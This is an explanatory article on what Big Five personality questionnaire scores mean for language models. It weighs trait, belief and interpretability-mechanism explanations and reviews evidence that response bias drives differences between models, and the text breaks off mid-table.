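# Explaining Personality Trait Scores in Language Models: Traits, Beliefs and Internal Mechanisms

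## What are trait scores, beliefs and mechanisms in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Psychologists measure human personality with questionnaires, and researchers now give language models the same questionnaires and compute scores for traits such as agreeableness or neuroticism.

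A language model's high score on agreeableness has several possible explanations. The model may have a general disposition to be warm and cooperative, which is how most of us would explain a person's high score. It may answer from a few beliefs about itself, for example that it is an assistant and that assistants are kind. Some identifiable pattern of activity inside the network may produce the answers. Or the questionnaire may yield a high number for reasons that have little to do with agreeableness.

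A trait score is the number a model gets for a trait on a questionnaire or test, such as 4.6 for agreeableness. Trait expression is behaviour or text that shows the trait, such as a gentle reply to a grieving user, whether or not anyone gave the model a questionnaire. A model could have either without the other.

### The network and the Assistant

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they train a network to predict what comes next in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that to continue a story well about two colleagues who want the same job, the network has to model what each of them wants and believes. They use the word "persona" for a character that a language model can simulate in this way.

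In post-training, developers give the network dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and adjust its parameters so that the Assistant's turns become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. The Assistant is therefore a persona too, the one that answers users. (One theory holds that post-training mostly selects and refines a persona that pre-training had already supplied.)

This makes the word "I" in a questionnaire ambiguous. An answer to "I worry about things" describes at best the Assistant, not the network, which will also answer as a nervous teenager or a retired general if prompted to. Marks and colleagues think it may be fraught to attribute beliefs and values to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as readers do with a character in a novel.

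### From answers to a score

The usual traits are the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists identified them through factor analysis, as Frising and Balcells note in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025). This statistical method is used to find a few dimensions behind the correlations among many answers. Extraversion covers talkativeness, assertiveness and energy, according to UBC Sauder's reference page *NEO Five Factor Inventory (NEO-FFI)*. Agreeableness covers good nature, cooperativeness and trust. Neuroticism is a tendency to get upset easily, and some questionnaires score it in reverse, as emotional stability.

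The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of questionnaire statements, which psychologists call items. Its 50-item Big Five questionnaire has ten items for each trait. Some are forward-keyed, meaning agreement counts towards the trait, and others are reverse-keyed, meaning agreement counts against it.

| Trait | A forward-keyed item | A reverse-keyed item |
|---|---|---|
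| Openness | Have a vivid imagination | Am not interested in abstract ideas |
| Conscientiousness | Am always prepared | Leave my belongings around |
| Extraversion | Am the life of the party | Don't talk a lot |
| Agreeableness | Sympathize with others' feelings | Feel little concern for others |
| Neuroticism | Get stressed out easily | Am relaxed most of the time |

This questionnaire scores emotional stability, so its own key has the two items in the last row the other way round. An item's keying depends on which end of the dimension the scale measures.

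In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) use two neuroticism items as illustrations: "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". The response scale runs from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). If a model answers 4 to the first item, the scorer keeps the 4 because the item is forward-keyed. If it answers 2 to the second, which is reverse-keyed, the scorer subtracts the 2 from 6 and gets 4. The model's neuroticism score on this two-item test is the mean of these values, 4. A scorer following the IPIP instructions would instead add them and get 8, but the mean stays on the original scale.

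Reverse scoring changes the result when a model gives the same answer to every item. A model that answered 4 to both items would get 4 on the first and 2 on the second, for a mean of 3, the middle of the scale. If both items were forward-keyed, the same answers would give a mean of 4.

A language model's answer to a questionnaire item depends on how the researcher obtains it, a choice that has no real counterpart when a person fills in a form. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built each prompt from an introduction, one item and a list of response options. They gave each item in a separate prompt so that its content could not influence the answers to other items. They then compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options as continuations and took the most probable option as the answer. A researcher can also average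 over the options, or let the model write freely and pick the number out of its text. If a model assigns a probability of 60% to "4" and 40% to "5", the most probable answer is 4 and the average is 4.4.

However the researcher extracts them, answers of this sort are self-report: the model's answers to questions about what it is like.

### Reliability and validity

Before they trust a test's scores, psychologists check whether the test is reliable and valid. A test is reliable if its measurements agree with one another, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy gives consistent measurements, but they are wrong.

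The most common index of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which looks at whether the items of a scale rise and fall together from one respondent to the next. For a scale of k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If two items have a correlation of 1 and each has a variance of 1, their total score has a variance of 4, and α = 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1. If their correlation is 0, the total has a variance of 2 and α is 0.

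Calculating alpha requires many respondents, and a single model looks like only one. Serapio-García and colleagues placed short biographical descriptions before the items (for example, a person who likes to remodel homes) and treated each combination of description and wording as a simulated respondent. Meyer and colleagues treated each of several dozen models as one respondent. Alpha therefore reflects differences among characters that one model plays in the first study and differences among models in the second, so a high value in one would not guarantee a high value in the other.

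Validity has several parts, and Serapio-García and colleagues check three. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with other measures of the same trait, as when two agreeableness scales by different psychologists give similar results. It has discriminant validity if its scores are relatively unrelated to measures of different traits. An agreeableness scale lacks this if its scores track extraversion as closely as they track agreeableness. A test has criterion validity if its scores are related to outcomes outside the test that theory connects with the trait. For a chatbot, the criterion of most interest is surely conduct, because its answers may be cooperative on every item even if it is obstructive when working with someone on a task.

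### Tools for looking inside the network

None of this requires examining the network's internal computations. The tools for doing that come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how those computations produce the network's behaviour.

They start from activations. A network processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, a vector h, for each word or word piece. These numbers are its activations. They differ from the network's weights, which stay fixed while it runs; the activations change with every input. In the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, each layer adds its contribution to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, with some technical details left out, as

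new h = old h + attention output + MLP output,

where attention moves information between positions in the text and the MLP, a small network within the layer, transforms the information at each position. Because everything goes into one running total, a researcher can read it, or add to it, at any layer.

A trait direction is a line in the space of possible activations along which activations differ between high and low expression of a trait. The simplest recipe is a subtraction:

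v = (mean h under high expression) − (mean h under low expression).

If the high-agreeableness activations averaged (3, 1) and the low ones (1, 1), v would be (2, 0), and only the first coordinate would matter. Real activation vectors often have thousands of coordinates. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) produced the two conditions by writing questionnaire answers into the prompt, with the target trait's items at their maximum or minimum and the other answers at random. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models play fictional characters and subtracted the average activations for the lowest scorers from those for the highest. Averaging cancels out random differences between prompts, but v still includes anything that varies with the trait. If the agreeable texts also happen to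 be longer or more polite, v will also reflect length and politeness.

A linear probe is a simple model that reads a quantity off the activations. For a trait score s, Frising and Balcells fit the regression

s = w·h + b,

in which w gives a weight to each coordinate of h and b is a constant. They average the activations of characters with the same score before fitting. If the probe predicts scores on examples that it did not see in training, the activations contain information about the trait. Whether the network makes any use of that information is a further question, and a probe alone cannot settle it.

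Steering goes some way towards settling it, because it is an intervention. While the network runs, the researcher replaces h with

h + αv,

where v is a direction and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards the high end of the trait and a negative α towards the low end; too large a push in either direction turns the output into gibberish. If the text becomes more agreeable, the push caused the change. It still does not follow that the network relies on v when nobody is pushing. To show that, one would have to show mediation: that some ordinary influence on the answers, such as a prompt or a round of training, works by way of v.

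Trait directions begin with a trait that the researcher has picked. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) begin with the activations and no labels at all. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation vector out of a large stock of components, or features, only a few of which are active at a time. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives the formula as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … ,

where each d is a feature's direction, each z is its strength on the text at hand, and b is a constant. Most of the z's are zero. The point of the exercise is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, whereas a feature often has a meaning that a person can guess from the texts that activate it. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, look for trait features by writing a high-trait and a low-trait reaction to the same situation and comparing which features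 become active. Researchers can then steer with a single feature by adding αd to h.

Adapters change the weights instead of the activations. In the common low-rank form, LoRA, the developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is a small correction:

W′ = W + sBA.

Setting s to zero removes the correction, and other values scale it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million, an adapter of rank 8 has only 65,536 trainable numbers. Because an adapter is trained on examples, it is well suited to trying to teach a model a new habit or belief and then testing what else has changed.

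### Three kinds of answer to "why this score?"

A trait-level explanation attributes a model's score to a general disposition. Zhang and colleagues take their notion of a trait from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who held that different situations can trigger the same tendency but produce quite different acts. Agreeableness, for example, may lead a model to offer reassurance in one conversation and compromise in another. On this account, a high agreeableness score is another instance of the same tendency. If the score is the only evidence for the disposition, saying that the model scores high because it is agreeable is circular, so the explanation is useful only if it also predicts how the model behaves outside the questionnaire.

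A belief-level explanation accounts for trait scores by what the model takes to be true of itself or the world. A belief here is a state whose content can be true or false, such as "People mostly mean well." Researchers attribute it to a model because it predicts answers and choices across many prompts. An axiom is a basic belief from which many of the model's other answers would follow, and which does not itself follow from them. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) draws on Aaron Beck's cognitive model from clinical psychology, in which several kinds of reaction in a person can express a single core belief. If a model's answers also depend on shared beliefs, changing one belief should shift many answers at once, including answers that belong to different traits.

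A language model playing a persona may say things it doesn't internally represent as true, just as an actor can declare on stage that the earth is flat without believing it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) separates what a persona says from what the network represents as true, using probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. A claim about a model's beliefs therefore has to specify whether it concerns the persona or the network.

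At the mechanism level, we explain an answer by the internal parts and operations that produce it. For example, activation along a certain direction in the middle layers might make "5" more probable after "I sympathize with others' feelings". This claim would need support from an intervention, and even then the explanation may be incomplete. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a behaviour may not be the only place where the network represents the concept.

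These explanations may all be true at once. A glass breaks because it is fragile and also because of how its molecules hold together. Likewise, a disposition could consist in a belief, and the network could represent that belief as a direction. But one explanation can also be true without another. For example, a model's answers might all come from the belief that a good assistant describes itself as kind. That belief would explain the agreeableness score very well but give no reason to expect kindness anywhere else.

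The score may also come from the questionnaire's design combined with response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale or to pick one option whatever the item says. When most items are forward-keyed, this bias can raise the score if the model tends to agree, or lower it if the model tends to disagree. Response bias also has a mechanism in the network, which a researcher could in principle find and steer. So finding a mechanism behind the answers does not, by itself, show that the score measures agreeableness.

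## Do traits cause behaviour, and could beliefs explain them?

Suppose a woman goes to a party every weekend, and a friend says this is because she is extraverted. Personality psychologists have argued for decades about whether such an explanation adds anything to the observation. Some think extraversion is a real property that makes her go. Others think the word only summarises what she does, or stands in for something more specific, such as a belief that strangers will like her.

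### The trait as a common cause

If extraversion makes her go, it is what psychologists call a latent variable: a quantity that nobody observes directly but that produces the answers to many questionnaire items at once. People who agree with "I like to go to parties" also tend to agree with "I like people", and on this view they do so because the same level of extraversion lies behind both answers. The usual factor model is

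x = c + λθ + e,

where x is the answer to an item, θ is the person's level on the trait, c is a constant and e is error. The loading λ expresses how strongly an item depends on the trait, and it is negative for reverse-keyed items.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, explain what this implies. If θ goes up by one unit, the expected answer to each item changes by that item's loading. The answer to an item with a loading of 0.8 should change twice as much as the answer to an item with a loading of 0.4, and every item with a sizeable loading should show a change. Among people with exactly the same θ, answers to different items should be unrelated, because the trait was the only thing connecting them.

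Psychologists can't observe θ directly, so they test the model by checking the correlations it implies. A good fit is limited evidence for the model because a different model can fit equally well. Borsboom and colleagues give an example in which a model with one latent variable and a model with two correlated latent variables predict exactly the same correlations, so no amount of questionnaire data could distinguish them.

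They also restrict what "cause" can mean here. Standard questionnaire data come from many people who each answer once. Such data can support the claim that differences in extraversion between people cause differences in their answers, but not the claim that one woman's extraversion caused her own answers, because the model treats her level as a constant, and a constant doesn't covary with anything. Similarly, the data behind "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" show only that less intelligent people score lower than he does. With height, changing one person can have the same effect as comparing two people, since Einstein in platform shoes could reach the same shelf as a taller man. A trait would be like height if changing one person's level had the same effects as swapping that person for someone already at the new level, and only a study of change within individuals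 can show whether it does.

### The circularity objection

A trait might also be just a summary of questionnaire answers. Researchers often derive the Big Five by principal component analysis, which computes each component as a weighted sum of the answers. Borsboom (2006) points out that such a score cannot cause the answers, since it is calculated from them.

Summaries of behaviour are useful for prediction, but using them as explanations is circular. Boag (2011), in *Explanation in personality psychology*, quotes the example of a factory that is said to make more goods than its rival because it is more productive. This explains nothing, because being more productive means making more goods. Likewise, if "extraverted" means "goes to parties and talks a lot", then extraversion doesn't explain party-going. To avoid this circularity, Boag requires that we be able to describe a cause without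 mentioning its effect.

Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, well-known defenders of the five-factor model, agree that a summary of behaviour can't explain that behaviour. According to Boag, they hold that traits are underlying tendencies that psychologists infer from behaviour, and that inferring them is useful because it allows new predictions, such as how someone will act years later. Boag replies that we still define a tendency to do x by x, so it isn't independent of what it is supposed to explain. Predicting one behaviour from three others also doesn't show what causes any of them. Similarly, once we know a glass's molecular structure, calling it fragile adds nothing to the explanation of why it breaks.

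Boag seems right that a trait word alone explains very little. But Boag allows that a trait could explain behaviour if psychologists described its properties independently, perhaps as properties of the nervous system. *Resurrecting the explanatory status of traits* goes further and rejects the assumption that a trait must either reduce to a material cause or explain nothing. The remaining objection is that explaining behaviour by a trait requires evidence of the trait besides that behaviour, and the same applies to beliefs.

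### Traits without a common cause

In *Dimensions of normal personality as networks in search of equilibrium*, Cramer, Geschwind and colleagues (2012) challenge the idea that a trait is the common cause of questionnaire answers. For example, someone who likes people goes to parties, makes friends there, and then has a reason to go to more parties. On this view, the answers correlate because the feelings and behaviours they describe reinforce one another, and "extraversion" is a name for the cluster. A change in one component should first affect the components most closely connected to it, and affect distant ones later or not at all.

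Part of their case was that the standard factor model fits personality data badly. A blog post on Replication Index, *the misguided attack of a meta psychometrician* (2019), replies that the rejected model let every item depend on only one trait. That is a silly assumption about real questionnaire items, and dropping it may make the model fit well enough without giving up traits. *The Utility of Network Analysis for Personality Psychology* (Schimmack and Gere, 2012) objects that network analysis is descriptive and can't test causal hypotheses. This is fair, but a factor model fitted to one round of questionnaires can't test them much better, because quite different models can imply the same correlations. To decide between the two views, researchers have to change something and observe the effects.

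Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda also describe a network, but theirs is inside the mind. The units of their cognitive-affective system are a person's ways of interpreting situations, expectations and beliefs, feelings, goals, and skills. A situation activates some of these units, which activate or inhibit others, and this process produces behaviour. A person's profile of "if this happens, then she does that" stays stable. Two children may be equally aggressive on average, although one lashes out when other children tease him and the other when an adult tells him off. A trait score averages across situations, so it misses this difference. Boag (2018), in *Personality Dynamics, Motivation, and the Logic of Explanation*, credits dynamic theories with avoiding many of the problems of latent traits, but doubts that they have dealt properly with motivation.

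William Fleeson's whole trait theory redefines a trait as the distribution of a person's states, with an average and a spread. A state has the same content as a trait but lasts for a short time, such as how outgoing someone is this hour. States vary widely within a person, and Fleeson's research suggests that everyone eventually shows the whole range, according to *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?*. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* gives a correlation of only .21 between a single report of an extraverted state and the trait, but averages over many states agree closely with trait questionnaires, as *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* notes. A trait score therefore predicts someone's average behaviour over a month much better than their behaviour in the next hour. The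 theory explains states by social-cognitive mechanisms, which could include beliefs.

### Beliefs underneath traits

Carol Dweck proposed that beliefs produce some of the patterns we call personality, and that changing those beliefs could change the patterns. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Beliefs About the Self Shape Personality and Behavior* summarises a lecture in which Dweck described an experiment by Greg Walton and Geoff Cohen. They taught African-American students entering college that doubts about being accepted are common and mostly unwarranted. Compared with a control group, these students approached professors more, joined in class discussion more, studied more and got better grades. Some of these changes would count as extraversion on a questionnaire and some as conscientiousness, yet changing one belief seems to have produced them all. However, these are behaviours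 rather than trait scores, and they all concern college life.

Daniel Cervone's knowledge-and-appraisal model explains in more detail how a belief could have such wide effects. In this model, knowledge consists of lasting beliefs about oneself and the world. People use it to make appraisals, which are on-the-spot judgements about what a particular situation means for them. A man who believes that he is shy may doubt himself at a party, in a job interview and when returning a faulty kettle. Another man's central belief may link different situations, and neither man's set of situations has to match a Big Five trait. Cervone also insists that a causal mechanism should lack the feature it explains, which rules out explaining shyness by a shyness module.

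Dweck saw a problem with the beliefs that psychologists had studied so far. Clifton and Crum (2024) report in *Beliefs that influence personality likely concern a situation humans never leave* that these beliefs correlated only weakly with broad traits, and that each usually affected behaviour in one situation or on one topic. The theory of planned behaviour, for example, is narrow by design because it predicts an act from beliefs about that act. Clifton and Crum suggest that the beliefs that influence personality are likely about the world as a whole, since people never leave it. The belief that a neighbourhood is dangerous matters only until you leave, whereas the belief that the world is dangerous applies everywhere, so it could produce behaviour that persists across situations and looks like a trait. They call this hypothesis speculative.

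Much of the evidence comes from a questionnaire on what Jeremy Clifton calls primal world beliefs, or primals. In *Primal World Beliefs*, Clifton, Baker and colleagues (2018) used 99 items to measure 26 primals. These include the overall belief that the world is good, broad beliefs that it is safe, enticing or alive, and narrower ones, such as that it is funny. They reason that people react sensibly to the world they perceive. Worry is prudent in a dangerous world, so people who think the world is dangerous should score higher on neuroticism. A trait label may then express "less who we are and more where we think we are".

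Clifton and colleagues tested this against Dweck's benchmarks: the beliefs should be as stable as trait scores, differ between people, and correlate substantially with the traits they are supposed to influence. The three broad beliefs had retest correlations averaging .88 after two weeks and .77 after 19 months. Among 524 participants, seeing the world as safe correlated −.44 with neuroticism (19% of the variance). Seeing it as good correlated .67 with optimism.

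These correlations were smaller in a larger and more representative sample. Perizonius, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2024), in *The world as I see it*, gave about 9,000 twins a Swedish version and a 30-item Big Five questionnaire. The strongest correlation between each trait and any of the four broadest beliefs was as follows.

| Trait | Belief: the world is … | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | enticing | .22 |
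| Conscientiousness | good | .17 |
| Extraversion | good | .32 |
| Agreeableness | good | .35 |
| Neuroticism | safe | −.33 |

Even the largest of these explains only about 12% of the variance. If world beliefs do cause traits, a single belief accounts for only a small part of the variation in a trait, at least as these questionnaires measure it. Low reliability may make the relationship look weaker than it is.

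It is also unclear whether beliefs shape traits or traits shape beliefs. An anxious temperament could make the world look dangerous, or the same genes could produce both the anxiety and the belief. Perizonius and colleagues estimate that genetic differences account for 21% to 49% of the variation in primals, compared with around 40% for personality traits. They also warn that family factors often confound correlations between psychological characteristics.

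Another worry is that the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing. One of Clifton's items states that most situations usually get better, not worse. Agreeing with this is very close to being an optimist, so the correlation of .67 is not very surprising. *Theorizing primal world beliefs* argues that Clifton's programme has produced a "trait theory of beliefs", in which the supposed beliefs come from factor analysis and everyday thinking about traits. If so, explaining behaviour by saying that someone "sees the world as unsafe" is as circular as explaining it by calling them "neurotic".

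Still, primals don't seem to be the Big Five reworded. Clifton and colleagues found that the three broad beliefs explained 6.2 percentage points more of the variance in interpersonal trust than the Big Five did, and 11.5 points more in gratitude. In *World Beliefs Predict Self-Reported Sustainable Behaviors Beyond Big Five Personality Traits*, Hämpke, Kerry and Clifton found that primals also improved predictions of environmentally friendly behaviour somewhat, in three studies with 1,534 Americans. But all these outcomes were self-reported, and people who describe the world warmly may also describe themselves warmly.

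### Does changing a belief change a trait?

In *Believing in an Enticing World*, Hämpke, Diller and colleagues (2024) tested the direction of influence with an experiment. They randomly assigned 247 students to an experimental or a control group, and both groups did short writing tasks for nine days. Students in the experimental group thought of something good, such as a favourite place, and then read a text suggesting that the world is full of such things. The control group wrote about neutral topics, such as their daily schedule.

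On a scale from 0 to 5, belief in an enticing world rose by 0.22 points in the experimental group and by 0.08 in the control group. Two weeks later the difference had disappeared. Curiosity, love of learning and optimism rose no more in the experimental group than in the control group, while well-being and life satisfaction rose significantly only in the control group. The students had also spent nine days writing about how enticing the world is, so they may have guessed which answers the researchers wanted.

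A mediation analysis did find small indirect effects: the tasks raised the belief, and students whose belief rose more also gained more in curiosity and the other outcomes. Hämpke and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from this, because the tasks had no positive effect overall. But the lack of an overall effect isn't strong evidence against the theory either, because the belief moved too little for the study to show whether curiosity depends on it. A one-point difference in the belief went with a difference of 0.19 points in curiosity, and the tasks raised the belief by about 0.13 points. If the belief affects curiosity to that extent, curiosity should have risen by 0.13 × 0.19, or roughly 0.02 points, on a scale from 0 to 4. The standard error of the effect on curiosity was 0.05, more than twice as large.

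The study didn't measure any Big Five trait as an outcome, so it can't show whether changing a world belief would change a trait. The evidence from cognitive therapy is more encouraging. Hämpke and colleagues cite numerous studies in which therapists changed patients' negative beliefs about themselves and the patients' symptoms decreased. But therapy also changes other things, including patients' daily activities, so the change in beliefs may not fully explain the improvement.

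### Telling a belief from a trait

A belief explanation escapes Boag's objection to traits only if it meets three conditions. Researchers must measure the belief separately from the trait, with questions that don't just ask about the trait again. The belief must imply particular answers, not just "more neuroticism". And changing the belief must change those answers.

In an invented example, a system holds the axiom "My mistakes cannot be undone." If that is true, it makes sense to worry before acting and to check one's work. The axiom implies nothing about parties, tidiness or bad moods. The made-up numbers below show how far agreement with each item shifts on a five-point scale when a system that didn't previously hold the axiom changes in one of two ways. Either its level of neuroticism rises or it comes to accept the axiom.

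| Item | Trait it counts towards | Shift if neuroticism rises | Shift if the axiom takes hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| I worry about things | Neuroticism | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| I think about what could go wrong | Neuroticism | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| I get irritated easily | Neuroticism | +0.5 | 0 |
| My mood changes a lot | Neuroticism | +0.4 | 0 |
| I check my work twice | Conscientiousness | 0 | +1.0 |
| I keep my things tidy | Conscientiousness | 0 | 0 |
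| I dislike parties | Extraversion (reverse-keyed) | 0 | 0 |

The neuroticism score is the mean of four items and rises by 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't show which change took place, but the pattern across items does. A common cause shifts all the neuroticism items together, in proportion to their loadings, and doesn't affect checking. The axiom shifts only some of the neuroticism items and some of the conscientiousness items. In people, neuroticism and conscientiousness tend to be negatively correlated, so a joint rise in worrying and checking is even harder to attribute to neuroticism.

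The comparison is fair only if both sides fix their predictions before seeing the answers. A trait theorist may reasonably say that checking one's work depends partly on neuroticism, since real items often depend on more than one trait, but must estimate that loading from earlier data. A belief theorist must write down in advance which answers the axiom implies. Otherwise they could find an axiom to fit any pattern, and it would only redescribe the answers.

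An increase in a narrower trait could also produce part of this pattern. If anxiety rose but not neuroticism as a whole, worry would increase and irritability wouldn't. The item about checking is therefore better evidence for the axiom than the two neuroticism items that didn't change. Adding a reverse-keyed item such as "Once I finish something, I don't look at it again" also helps, because the axiom should lower agreement with it, whereas a bias towards agreeing would raise it.

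The network view is harder to rule out, because worrying might directly cause checking. One could test this by getting the system to check less without changing the axiom. If worry also falls, the two habits are probably reinforcing each other. If worry stays the same until the system learns that its mistakes can be undone, and then both fall, the axiom is the better explanation.

To run this test on a language model, a researcher would have to measure the belief with prompts that don't repeat the questionnaire, predict how changing the belief would shift the answer to each item, and then change it and compare the answers with the predictions.

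## What do personality questionnaires measure in language models?

A prediction about how a belief would shift a model's answers is worth testing only if those answers depend on the content of the questionnaire items. Serapio-García and colleagues provide the best evidence that answers can depend on content. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families with two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). They also gave each model 11 tests of related characteristics, such as aggression, creativity and values.

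The researchers simulated 1,250 respondents for each model by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five versions of the response scale. The biographies contain little information about personality. One is about someone who likes mushroom ravioli, never met their father and works in an animal shelter. Each respondent kept the same biography and wording on every test, so the researchers could correlate scores from different tests.

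### Evidence that the scores are reliable and valid

Reliability depended mostly on post-training. For the base version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters, which had only been pre-trained, Cronbach's alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. For the instruction-tuned version of the same size, which had also been trained to follow instructions, reliability averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones were usually more reliable.

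Validity followed a similar pattern. Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of .90 in GPT-4o and the largest PaLM model, but about zero in the three base Llama 2 models. The scores distinguished less well between different traits. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, same-trait correlations averaged .84, only .28 more than correlations between different traits, which must have averaged around .56 in absolute size. So a simulated respondent with a high score on one trait tended to have unusually high or low scores on others.

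The scores also correlated with the other tests roughly as they do in people. In the larger PaLM models, for example, agreeable respondents scored low on aggression. But those tests were questionnaires too, and a model could produce the expected correlations just from having learned which descriptions go together. Serapio-García and colleagues raised this problem and then compared the scores with social media posts that the models wrote in character.

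They then tried to set the traits by putting adjectives such as "talkative" and "anxious" into the prompt, with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely" to request one of nine levels of a trait. In 11 of the 12 models they tried, the average correlation between the requested level and the score was at least .80. The largest PaLM model's median score changed by an average of 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest levels, while Mistral 7B Instruct's changed by 0.78. Setting all five traits at once was harder. The smallest PaLM model's agreeableness went from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt mentioned only agreeableness, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it also set the other four traits.

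Large instruction-tuned models can consistently answer a long questionnaire in character. However, all the variation in these tests came from the researchers' prompts, so the tests can't show that one model is more agreeable than another when neither has been given a character to play.

### Separating the trait from response bias

In 2023, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reported that models often agreed with both an item and its opposite, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted", an early sign that default answers might be less meaningful. Meyer and colleagues calculated how much of the difference between models comes from this kind of response bias. They gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models (46 open and 10 proprietary), with each item in a fresh conversation and no biography, and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993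 people who took the same questionnaire.

They assume that a respondent's answer to an item is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level on the trait, and e is noise. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is positive for a respondent who leans towards the high end of the scale and negative for one who leans towards the low end.

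Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. Putting in the two values of k then gives

forward mean = θ + b,

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b,

where the reverse mean uses the raw answers, before any reverse scoring. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, because θ enters the two formulas with opposite signs. If they differ mainly in response bias, those with high forward means will have high reverse means too, because b enters both with the same sign. Provided that trait and bias are unrelated across respondents, the covariance of the two means is

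variance of b − variance of θ.

The correlation between the means is negative when the trait accounts for more of the variation than bias does, and positive when bias accounts for more. It had opposite signs in people and language models.

| Trait | Correlation in 20,993 people | Correlation in 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 |
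| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 |

The share of the variation due to bias is (1 + r)/2, where r is this correlation. For neuroticism, bias accounts for 84% of the variation between models and 9% of the variation between people. Across the five traits, the range is 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations are still positive without them, from +.55 to +.74.

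The two formulas also yield estimates for a single model:

trait estimate = m + (forward mean − reverse mean)/2,

bias estimate = (forward mean + reverse mean)/2 − m.

A hypothetical model might have a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.8 on an agreeableness scale that runs from 1 to 5. Its trait estimate is 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2, and its bias estimate is 8.0/2 − 3 = 1.0. The model is barely more agreeable than the midpoint, but its answers to both kinds of item lean one point towards the high end of the scale. A researcher who used only forward-keyed items would score it at 4.2 and call it very agreeable, while using only reverse-keyed items would give a score of 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 and make it look disagreeable.

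In Meyer and colleagues' data, some models were biased towards high answers and others towards low ones, so the bias isn't simply a tendency to say yes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found the same pattern in yes/no questions about logic, where some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". Nobody seems to know yet what causes these biases.

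### Why a biased scale can look reliable

Response bias can also produce a high alpha. If every item is forward-keyed, a model's tendency to give high or low answers shifts its scores on all the items in the same direction, so the items correlate across models. If half the items are reverse-keyed, reverse scoring reverses the bias on those items, and this correlation disappears.

Meyer and colleagues checked this with the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk-taking. The risk measures included choices between lotteries, where the risky option might be "A" in one problem and "B" in the next. Among the models, the higher the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the less strongly the items correlated with one another (r = −.95). Alpha was between .85 and .96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, but around zero or negative on balanced scales. In people, the relationship was weaker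 (r = −.41), and their answers to items on balanced scales still correlated with one another.

They repeated the analysis under ten prompting conditions, for example with earlier items visible or with the response options reversed, and the correlation never got weaker than −.83. The Big Five result also hardly changed when they dropped reverse-keyed items that contained a negation, so the problem isn't that models often handle negation badly. A high alpha across default models is therefore almost no evidence for a trait unless the scale is balanced.

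### What default models have in common

The 81–90% figure describes differences between models, not the share of any one model's score that is bias. If 56 thermometers hang in the same room, nearly all the variation in their readings is error, even if each is close to the true temperature. Likewise, models might differ mostly in bias because they are all about equally agreeable.

Default models seem to be very alike. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families, and differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores. This is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' result because the two percentages are shares of different totals. Together, the results suggest that models differ little and that most of the small difference is bias. In the same study, four of the five traits merged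 into one, with correlations of at least .92. We can't learn much about a single trait, such as conscientiousness, from a score that rises and falls with three others.

The models share a flattering profile. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave the BFI to three OpenAI models 20 times each and compared their mean scores with human norms.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
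|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
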